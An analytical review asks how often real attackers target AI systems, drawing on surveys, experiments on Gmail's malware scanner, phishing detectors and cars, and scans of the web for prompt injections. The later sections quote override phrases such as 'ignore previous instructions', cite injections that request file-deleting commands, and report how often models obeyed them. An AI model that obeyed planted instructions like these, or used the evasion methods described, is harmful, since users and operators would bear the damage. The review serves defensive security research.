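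The researchers conclude that attackers in the literature often change an unrealistic share of the data. But the share of public data used in the comparison is only an upper limit on what an attacker could change. If a company takes 30% of its data from public websites and an attacker controls a tenth of those pages, the attacker can change 3% of the company's data.

The shop has the opposite problem, since customers write much of its training data even though none of it is public. If it fine-tunes on 200,000 conversations, changing 10% of them would take 20,000 fake chats, and somebody would surely notice. The fraudster with 60 chats changes 0.03%. The shop needs to know whether that is enough, and it can't learn this from a paper that tests nothing below 10%. Grosse and colleagues mention newer attacks that need less than 3%, and call for more research on such attacks.

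An attacker could plant a backdoor in a publicly available model and wait for companies to download it, without needing any of their data. Nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied victims who do this, so it is one of the areas where research matches practice fairly well.

#### How many queries an attacker could send

The researchers made a similar comparison for attacks that work by querying a model.

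| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers that need it | Model extraction papers that need it | Respondents who set this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | about 16% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | about 16% |

Most evasion papers describe attacks that use 100 to 1,000 queries, but very few respondents set their limits in that range. Grosse and colleagues count this as a mismatch and recommend that researchers aim for fewer than 100. Comparing the table row by row makes the research look less realistic than it is, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is 50,000 or where there is none. If we add up the rows, an attack with 1,000 queries would fit about 24% of the respondents' systems, and one with 100 queries about 29%. (The researchers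 do the second sum themselves for model extraction.) Cutting the number of queries tenfold therefore gains only five percentage points. An attack would need fewer than 100 queries to fit the next 16%.

Systems without a limit may not stay that way, because a developer can easily add one. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues say that security assessments "should not rely on changeable configurations". The same advice applies to companies, because a model that outsiders can't query today becomes exposed when someone adds a chat box to the website.

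#### What the survey can't tell

The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. The researchers warn that respondents know only about the access they intended to give. A leaked password or an open admin page would not appear in their answers. Actual exposure could therefore be higher, especially to attackers who start with the surrounding software.

The survey also provides little evidence about applications like the shop's assistant. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and prompt injection was not among the six attacks. Prompt injection requires little access, so a low figure for white-box evasion in 2023 is no reason to expect few prompt injections now.

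Practitioners' reports of attacks may also be unreliable. When Grosse and colleagues asked how easily an attack could be detected, on a scale of 1 to 100, the answers spread evenly around 50, roughly as they would if people were guessing, so the question was unusable. Some companies do notice attacks, since an earlier survey led by Grosse had collected reports of poisoning and evasion in practice. But a company that can't tell model extraction from heavy use won't know to report that its model has been copied.

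### The case for assuming the worst

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have gone too far in giving attackers generous access. Researchers who do this usually say that it is the purpose of security testing. The paper critiques in detail an attack published at a major security conference in 2023.

The attack targeted a model that flags suspicious access to patient records in a hospital. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to read a particular record and hides the request among others. The attack's designers assumed that this person could see the whole detection model and knew all or part of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues object that the hospital's IT staff would run such a model, and that a corrupt IT employee could bypass it altogether. The log contained about 82,500 accesses a week, so knowing 30% of it meant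 knowing nearly 25,000. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 accesses a week. The original attack also allowed for watching colleagues, but it would take about 177 such physicians to observe that many accesses.

Their larger complaint is that reviewers accept assumptions like these from people who propose attacks, but expect a proposed defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, can query the model without limit and may use methods nobody has invented yet. Researchers respond by trying to perfect the model. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in a widely available IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or improve the model itself. This approach leaves out measures such as monitoring who sends the queries.

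The strict standard has a good record, though. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool. The researchers adapted their attacks and got around seven defences, which would have appeared to work if tested only with existing attacks.

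Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, including details of AI models. Eykholt and colleagues describe how outside researchers found source code and credentials of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, on a misconfigured server. With these, an attacker could have downloaded information about the model and prepared evasions privately. An ordinary software mistake can thus give an attacker white-box access, even when getting it from the model itself looks far-fetched.

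This dispute is easier to settle if we separate what attackers know from what the system lets them do. A company can't make an attacker forget a leaked model, so a defence shouldn't depend on the model staying secret. But the company controls how many requests it answers. Athalye and colleagues wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". That is right for an attacker with a private copy, who can compute for as long as they like, but it doesn't mean a tester should ignore a limit on the live service. Eykholt and colleagues compare such a limit to the way a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. We don't call the page insecure just because unlimited guessing would eventually succeed.

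Query limits have weaknesses, as Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can open many accounts and send a few queries from each. A limit also won't stop an attack that works on the first attempt, perhaps because the attacker perfected it on a copy of the model. It makes sense to test the model against a knowledgeable attacker, test the whole application with its limits switched on, and report both results.

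*attacks that matter* (2021), a talk on Carlini's website, judges research by whether it has new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. It says researchers are "now really good at generating adversarial examples" and urges them to attack real systems next, such as content filters and malware detectors. According to the talk, attackers can hardly query a malware detector's model, and the usual measures of a small change don't matter there.

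### What vendors accept and what experts expect

Researchers who find a flaw in a real product need to report it to someone who can fix it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the vulnerability policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no policy for receiving reports, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, 80% accepted adversarial examples and 71% accepted prompt injection. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

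This makes it harder to judge claim (a), that academic attacks are rare, from the number of reports. A researcher who finds a prompt injection may have nowhere to report it, or may learn that the vendor doesn't regard it as a vulnerability. A small number of reports may therefore reflect the vendors' policies as much as their products.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and 260 academic articles. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws, while most of the incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful or false output. Much of this gap may come from the choice of sources, so it doesn't show that researchers study the wrong problems. The incidents came from a database that covers many kinds of social harm and accepts submissions from journalists, users and researchers. A journalist can see a chatbot's offensive answer but not the theft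 of a model. The articles came from security conferences, where one would expect papers on technical flaws.

Expert opinion is another, less direct source of evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Attacks on AI systems were one of 24 risks considered, but were not among the five most severe. The top five included cyberattacks, but that category covers people who use AI as a weapon.

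Attacks on AI could be common and still rank lower on this list. The experts rated severity over five years on a scale that went up to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a common attack with moderate losses would score below an unlikely disaster. One participant expected frequent "substantial" incidents (losses of $1 million to $100 million, for example) and a small chance of catastrophe, because companies adopt AI faster than they secure it.

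The ratings have limitations. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 103 of them rated attacks on AI systems. People who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than their colleagues. The category also combined flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware, so the scores can't show whether the danger lies in the model or in ordinary software.

In the written comments, one expert said "The model is not where the vulnerability is" and argued that the companies that deploy models should secure the system around them. Another blamed the model itself, because it treats administrators' and users' prompts alike, but also thought that only safeguards outside the model could help, and expected some attacks to get past those too.

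## Experiments on attacks against deployed products

An attacker who can reach a model won't necessarily succeed. In a product, ordinary software controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. An attack may therefore fool the model but fail against the product, or succeed without touching the model. Researchers have tested this on Gmail's malware scanner and on cars, which are commercial products. They have also tested it on phishing detectors, using complete research systems of a kind that security companies also run.

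### Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most thorough malware checks on every one. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Gmail first compares a file with signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type, partly with a small neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner designed for that type. If an attacker gets Magika to misclassify a PDF, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs.

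Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model and Gmail used the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access without breaking into anything. They used gradients to find the bytes that most affected the model's output, and changed them until the predicted file type changed. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them.

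Many of those files would no longer have opened, but an attacker needs malware to still work after the changes. The researchers therefore repeated the attack, changing only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as comments in a PDF. With this restriction, they had to change 13 bytes to fool Magika on 90% of files in seven common formats.

This success rate is for Magika alone, and Gmail has other checks. Gmail immediately rejects a file named "sample.exe", and it seems to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. To get a malicious PDF through, the researchers removed the extension, chose a sample that popular antivirus programs already missed, and altered it to fool older file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some computers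 the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The experiment shows that an attacker can get past all of Gmail's scanning, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

Google's simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a different random start and keep the new weights private. This cut the attack's success rate with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%, but an attacker can train many models of their own and look for changes that fool all of them. With enough models, this worked almost as well as having the real one. Another defence was to train Magika on altered files, but this reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90% when the training covered changes of 15 bytes.

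The defence Google adopted scrambles each file before it reaches the model. It passes every block of 16 bytes through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. An attacker who knows the method can train models with other keys, but changes that fool those models rarely fool Gmail's. Even with 512 such models, an attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The defence also fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the key and the weights trained with it have to stay secret.

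Having to change 50 bytes instead of 13 adds less work for an attacker than it may seem, because most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file that nobody looks at. The researchers acknowledge that byte counts don't measure an attacker's real effort, and that large changes, even random ones, can still fool the defended model. The defense's main benefit is that downloading the public version of Magika no longer helps an attacker much.

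### Phishing detectors

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords. Many recent detectors look for such pages in three steps:

1. Open the page and take a screenshot.
2. Find the logo and compare it with a list of known brands' logos.
3. If a logo matches, check whether the page's address belongs to that brand.

A page with PayPal's logo at an address that isn't PayPal's is probably phishing. If no logo on the page matches the detector's list, the detector usually lets the page through, because it would otherwise block every legitimate site missing from that list. So a page that imitated our small online shop would pass.

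Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, attacked DynaPhish, a research system that searches Google for unfamiliar logos and enters made-up passwords on login pages to see if the site accepts them. Its main components use neural networks modified to resist adversarial examples. The modification only made gradients hard to compute, a weakness that Athalye and colleagues had exposed in other defences in 2018, although the developers had reported that it stopped nearly all adversarial examples. Roh and colleagues got around the modification and then attacked the whole pipeline. They measured recall, the share of phishing pages that the detector catches.

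| Attack on DynaPhish | What the attacker knows | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay a pattern that stops the detector finding any logo, button or form | The model that finds objects on the page | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Overlay a pattern that fools both the logo matching and the check for a login page | Both of those models | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Cover half the logo with a white box | Nothing about the detector | 0.79 | 0.48 |

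Having several models helped against the second attack. Separate attacks on the logo matching and the login check succeeded 88% and 84% of the time, but only 67% of pages got through when the attacker had to fool both together. Having several models didn't help against the first attack, because both later models rely on the one that finds objects. The login check depended so heavily on where the objects were that it recognised a login page from empty boxes on a blank background, and almost always failed without the boxes.

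Blurring the image slightly was a simple and effective defence, raising the detection of altered logos from 1.5% to 73%, compared with 87% for unaltered ones. But Roh and colleagues blurred logos they had already altered, and an attacker who knew about the blurring could try to design alterations that survive it. Roh and colleagues criticise earlier studies for ignoring attackers who adapt in this way.

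The starting recall of 0.76 was also generous. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that DynaPhish caught only 22% of 4,190 real phishing pages. Roh and colleagues, by contrast, used pages that the detector's developers had collected, and assumed that the step with made-up passwords always worked. In the sample used by Ji and colleagues, about half the pages had no login form, and rare designs counted as much as common ones. Their larger test of 451,514 pages gave better results for Phishpedia, a simpler detector, but it missed 30% even with an updated list of logos. Many phishing pages therefore get past these detectors without any attack on the model, for example because the brand may not be on the list or the page may have no logo.

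#### Logos that load late

An attacker can also delay a page's logo until after the detector has taken its screenshot. *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, reports that few papers on such detectors specify when the screenshot is taken, and that those few give a time of about two seconds. The attacker adds a short script that makes the logo load later than that, so the screenshot contains only part of the logo or none of it, while the visitor eventually sees the complete page. The detector can then let the page through even if its model judges the screenshot correctly. The attacker needs no queries and no knowledge of the model, only a rough idea of when the detector takes the screenshot.

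The researchers tested this attack on 24 phishing pages hosted on their own server. When the screenshot showed a quarter of the logo or less, two detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, went from catching all 24 pages to catching none. PhishLLM, which uses a language model, still caught about 30%. VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, caught slightly more when the logo was hidden, but it had missed over a third of the unaltered pages.

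The detector could wait longer, but then it would take longer to find new phishing sites, and the attacker could delay the logo further. Too long a delay, however, may make the visitor suspicious.

### Whether people notice

An altered phishing page that gets past a detector may still fail if people can see that something is wrong. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the US. They told participants that the study was about phishing and asked each to judge 15 screenshots, 7 of which were legitimate. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

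| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers: new background | 50% |
| Altered by the researchers: extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by the researchers: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Altered by the researchers: added typos | 85% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Adding typos to a phishing page to evade a detector seems to make the page less convincing to people. Participants recognised 62% of the evasive pages overall, and much of the increase over unaltered pages came from the typos. The other three alterations made no significant difference, and people who correctly identified those pages as phishing seldom mentioned the alteration as the reason.

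Suppose that 25 of every 100 ordinary phishing pages get past a detector, and that adding typos raises this to 95. Readers miss 49% of ordinary pages, so about 12 of the 100 would deceive someone who saw them. Readers miss only 15% of pages with typos, so this number would rise to about 14. A new background that evaded the detector equally well, and that readers missed about as often as ordinary pages, would raise it to about 47. The two alterations would look equally dangerous if judged only by the detector's error rate.

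The researchers tested their own alterations only on a detector they had trained. The real pages are better evidence about commercial detectors. Readers found these pages easier to recognise than ordinary phishing.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) showed 126 participants screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector, along with 2 legitimate pages. The researchers told participants only that the survey was about website content, because people get no warning before they see a phishing page in everyday life. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, so most of them deceived most people.

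Draganovic and colleagues chose the 18 pages from hundreds, most of which they describe as poorly made, so we can't conclude that most pages that evade a detector are convincing. Their participants were mostly under 35 and from German-speaking countries, and someone who agrees that a page looks like Netflix might not type in a password. IT experts became more sceptical than others in the second half of the survey. The researchers had put the most convincing pages first, so the experts may just have been better at spotting poor imitations.

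In the study of late-loading logos, 247 people watched videos of pages loading. Even after a warning that phishers may tamper with loading, they trusted 72% of the altered pages. This part of the study included no normally loading pages, so we don't know how much the delays reduced trust. In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that people began to notice the difference when a page took about four seconds to load. An attacker thus has roughly two seconds after the detector's screenshot to show the logo before visitors notice. A detector that waited five seconds would remove that gap, although noticing a delay doesn't always make people suspicious. Even when the page took five seconds to load, the most conspicuous delay tested, 57% of people still trusted it.

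### Road signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks and tested them on four recent car models from leading brands, which they borrowed or rented. The attacks use printed patches to stop a car recognising a sign, and the researchers stuck these on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches using public AI models and relied on the patches also working on the cars.

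The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% for attacks moved from one model to another. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop sign in the same car, worked every time. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't display the sign. The researchers didn't test whether a car would drive through a junction.

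To find out why, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory has to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so a patch that hides a sign must work during the whole approach, while a fake sign has to work only for a moment.

Suppose the car has m chances to recognise a sign, and the attack works on each chance with probability x, independently of the others. Then:

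probability that the sign stays hidden = xᵐ

probability that the car remembers a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 0.5 and m is 5, a real sign stays hidden 3% of the time, while the car remembers a fake sign 97% of the time. Earlier papers averaged the results over the approach, which would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated one published hiding attack to account for the car's memory, its success rate fell from 57% to 7%, even with full access to the model. The patch worked well from far away but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. They estimated that a fake sign would succeed 64% of the time without access to the target model, but they did not try fake signs on the cars.

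The road test may understate how well hiding attacks work on a real road, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. If a car can recognise a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to do so, it has about 22 chances at that speed but only about 4 at 30 mph. By the formula, a patch that works 80% of the time on each chance would keep the sign hidden in under 1% of approaches at 5 mph and in 41% at 30 mph. The chances aren't really independent, since a patch that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19, and this also helps the attacker.

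Memory can't fully explain the failures. The car without it resisted every attack, and the one car that the patches fooled had it.

### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and alerts administrators when something looks like an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that the way companies use these systems makes evasion difficult. An outside attacker doesn't see the alerts, so they can't learn from their failed attempts. They can either change their traffic with unpredictable results, or train their own model on similar traffic and hope that an attack that evades it also evades the real system.

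Attackers also have less control over the model's input than many experiments assume. The model usually reads features, which are numbers calculated from the traffic, such as the length of the longest packet. A researcher can edit those numbers directly, but an attacker can only change the packets. Suppose an attack would look normal if its longest packet were 900 bytes instead of 400. The attacker can add 500 bytes of padding, but this also increases the average packet length and the total amount of data, which may make the traffic look suspicious in another way. The change also has to survive any further processing before the numbers reach the model, and the attack still has to work when the packets arrive.

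Retraining can also hinder attackers. Normal traffic changes over time, so a company may regularly retrain its model on recent data, and an attack designed for an earlier version may then fail. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, continuous retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. The Gmail experiment suggests that this protection is limited, because retraining helped only until the attacker used many models at once. Retraining on live traffic also gives outsiders a chance to poison the training data.

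### What a successful test leaves open

The system around the model made some of these attacks harder and others easier. A success rate measured on a model alone can therefore be too high or too low for the product, and we can't tell which without looking at the rest of the system.

A researcher's successful attack on a product shows that the attack is possible, but not that criminals use it or would gain from it. The Gmail attack needed expertise in both machine learning and file formats. A criminal could send test files to their own account, as the researchers did, but one who already has malware that popular scanners miss could instead put it on a website and email a link. Google deployed its defence before the paper came out, so copying the published method probably wouldn't work now. The phishing experiments counted pages that a detector or a reader misjudged, not stolen passwords.

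A detector can miss a criminal's phishing page even if the criminal didn't try to evade it. A blurred logo may be deliberate or just a bad copy, and the detector might have missed the page anyway because it didn't know the brand.

Failed tests are also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on each car. An attacker who owned the same model could keep printing new patches until one worked, although it would be easier to put a bag over the sign.

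## Observations of what attackers do

To find out whether criminals use these attacks, we need to look at what criminals have made, such as phishing pages, hidden text on websites, malware and payment records. Researchers first searched such material for attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "phishing" and "harmless". More recently, they have also looked for attacks on language models.

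### Phishing pages that confused a detector

For the paper on gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company which pages its phishing detector couldn't classify with confidence. The detector uses several image models to recognise logos, compare whole pages and find login forms, then scores each page. It automatically blocks or allows pages with clear scores and sends the rest to a human analyst. The researchers looked only at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022, the detector gave unclear scores to 9,174 pages.

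Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The rest were just very different from the detector's training data, for example because a page used a new logo. For the 100 candidates, the researchers worked out what had probably confused the detector.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
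| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Part of the logo or text masked | 3 |

The counts total 147 because some pages used several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. An attacker can do all of this with an ordinary image editor and no knowledge of the detector.

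Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that nobody used gradients, because only the attackers could confirm that. Their search was also more likely to find crude tricks than sophisticated ones. A fully successful adversarial example would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The researchers then chose their candidates by eye, and changes computed with gradients can be too small to see. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weak evidence that attackers use nothing else. It also doesn't show how many of the pages stole a password.

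Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. In their slides, they say they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The search could have missed incidents that journalists described in other words, such as "fooled". Still, nothing in these records suggests that such attacks became anywhere near as common as the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020, when it said that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

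### What a blocked attacker learns

Real systems give attackers little feedback, which is one reason to expect simple tactics. The phisher in this study couldn't see the detector's score. To find out whether a page had evaded detection, they would have had to buy the company's security product, visit the page and wait to see whether the product blocked it.

Facebook's spam defence is harder still to learn from. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer has to get past four layers:

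1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, so it blocks anyone who sends many rapid queries to study the system.
2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a model that detects nudity.

Most evasion research targets a model like the one in Facebook's fourth layer. A spammer whose post disappears from Facebook usually can't tell which layer caught it. Facebook can respond by banning the user, removing the post, showing a puzzle or waiting. An attacker who is about to be banned gains little from computing the perfect image. A suspicious result in one layer can also lead to stricter limits in another.

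The 2021 phishing contest gave attackers much better feedback, because the detectors returned their exact scores. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that each of seven detectors rated the chance of phishing below 10%. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations of page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies. Then they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. Copying a model takes many more, so they relied on their own expertise instead. The scoring rules influenced their choice of method. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12 of 42. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, which uses many queries but little human time. A criminal who can query a detector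 freely might prefer an automated attack.

The contest shows how much effort different methods take, but not which ones criminals choose, because most participants were security enthusiasts. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks, rather than computing an adversarial example. The attacks would need to have no obvious common feature that defenders could look for.

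### Alleged real-world cases

MITRE, which maintains CVE records, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that includes case studies. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined whether such cases were real attacks. They counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and the attacker meant harm. They also asked whether the attack would have achieved the attacker's goal, whether the attacker had an easier way to reach that goal, and whether ordinary measures could have prevented the attack.

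The final set of eight cases leaves out those with no other detailed source and those in which people did everything by hand. It adds some well-known papers that claimed to be practical.

| Case | Assessment by Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless strings to malware to fool Cylance's antivirus product | Reported to the company, no confirmed attack |
| Copying Proofpoint's spam filter to design emails that evade it | Reported to the company, and other parts of the filter still worked |
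| A face-recognition company's code and data on a misconfigured server | Reported to the company, no confirmed attack |
| Copying a translation service by querying it | Academic, and copying every language pair would take too much work |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic, and the patch attracts attention |
| A sound that fools a voice-based identity check | Academic, and seems to need a room of known size |
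| Fake identities in a Chinese government tax system | A real fraud, but stronger identity checks could have largely prevented it |
| Microsoft's Bing copying Google's search results | No objection, but neither side needed machine learning |

Raff and colleagues don't say how many of the eight cases survived. Six have no confirmed attacker. Bing is the only case without an objection, but it is an odd example of an attack on AI, and Microsoft denied copying the results in the way Google described. The tax fraud is the only clear case of a malicious attack that caused harm. The criminals stole people's photos, turned them into moving deepfakes that passed the face check, and collected $77 million with false invoices. The deepfakes looked like the people in the photos, so this was more like wearing a good mask than making an invisible change to an image.

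The review leaves out attacks that people carried out by hand, so it supports the claim that attacks computed by machine are rare, but it doesn't show that attacks on models in general are rare. In 2016, for example, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages by sending it such messages while it was learning from them. This was a successful poisoning attack on a live product, and it embarrassed Microsoft, but the review excludes it because nobody used an algorithm. The review would probably exclude the phishing tricks above for the same reason.

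The Cylance case also shows when attacking the model can make sense. Home users could buy the product, so an attacker could take it apart and find the strings that made it treat a file as safe. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences in that case, but they mainly argue, with support from a cost model, that most companies don't need a more robust model.

### Prompt injections on public websites

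Attackers who use prompt injection often leave readable text behind, which makes their attempts easier to find. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The search looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Many matches were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers examined them, grouping them where possible, to decide which ones addressed an AI system.

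The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in every million and one host in 87,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. The additional cases are useful for studying the content of injections but not how common they are, because the researchers found them by searching for phrases used in injections.

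Most of the injections are copies or slight variations of one another. When the researchers grouped similar wordings into templates, 54 templates covered 95% of the total. The most common template, used in 3,504 injections, is an instruction for the model to ignore its other instructions and return random numbers. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Some were in text of the same colour as the background, and over half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display.

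The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply |
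| Replace the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | Ignore all previous instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it could be self-defence. In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the injections came from the site's own operator, and the usual targets were programs that copy web content. A site owner who makes such a program produce random numbers may only want to stop the copying. Only 220 injections came from users of someone else's site, for example in comments. The planted review in the TicketOracle experiment is an attack of this type, which seems to be rare on the public web.

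In 157 of the disruptive injections, attackers asked the model for harmful commands, such as one that deletes a database's table of users or all the files on a computer. These commands do no damage unless the model's output reaches a program that runs them.

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar scan by Google. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for suspicious phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone, or attempts to get assistants to recommend a business. Others were meant to be helpful and told the assistant what to include in a summary. One site had text meant to send AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

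Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find many uses of the advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale. The results of the two scans agree well, but both searched the same archive with similar keywords, so they would tend to miss the same things.

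The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. The increase is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is weak evidence of how large the threat is.

### Whether models obey

Finding an injection on a website shows at most that someone attempted an attack. To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer. The models obeyed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%).

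| Form of the page | Share of trials in which the model obeyed | Share that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three small models had the highest rate, 8%, on plain text. The researchers think HTML helps a model recognise an injection because the code shows that someone has hidden the text. When a program strips out the code, the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

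Long pages also overloaded some models, which then gave no answer and so couldn't follow the injection. These failures don't explain most of the difference, because leaving them out raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, and snapshots had the same low rate with few errors. However, a snapshot may omit some hidden text, so the model may not have seen every injection. An ordinary program that converts HTML to text would also drop the headers, so the plain-text figure may include trials in which the model never saw the injection.

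We can't infer from these percentages how often an attack on the shop's assistant would succeed. Following an injection usually meant writing something silly instead of a summary, and the models had no tools that could cause harm. Most of the injections were crude, and nobody had tailored them to a particular application. The two commercial models followed injections in 5 of 800 trials, but a determined attacker could test many wordings in private and use only the best. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and still followed it.

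### What web scans miss

A keyword search finds only the wordings included in it. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it excludes most injections in other languages, images, disguised text or unusual phrasing. A page can also show the injection only to AI agents and send a harmless version to the archive. Searches can also produce false alarms. For example, a scan could easily flag a report on web injections by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, because it opens with a message telling AI agents not to follow the examples below.

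Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. An attacker who targets a single company, as in the compromise of the coding tool Cline, needs only one copy of the injection, which a scan of half an archive could easily miss. The shop's uploaded manuals and support chats would not appear in such an archive.

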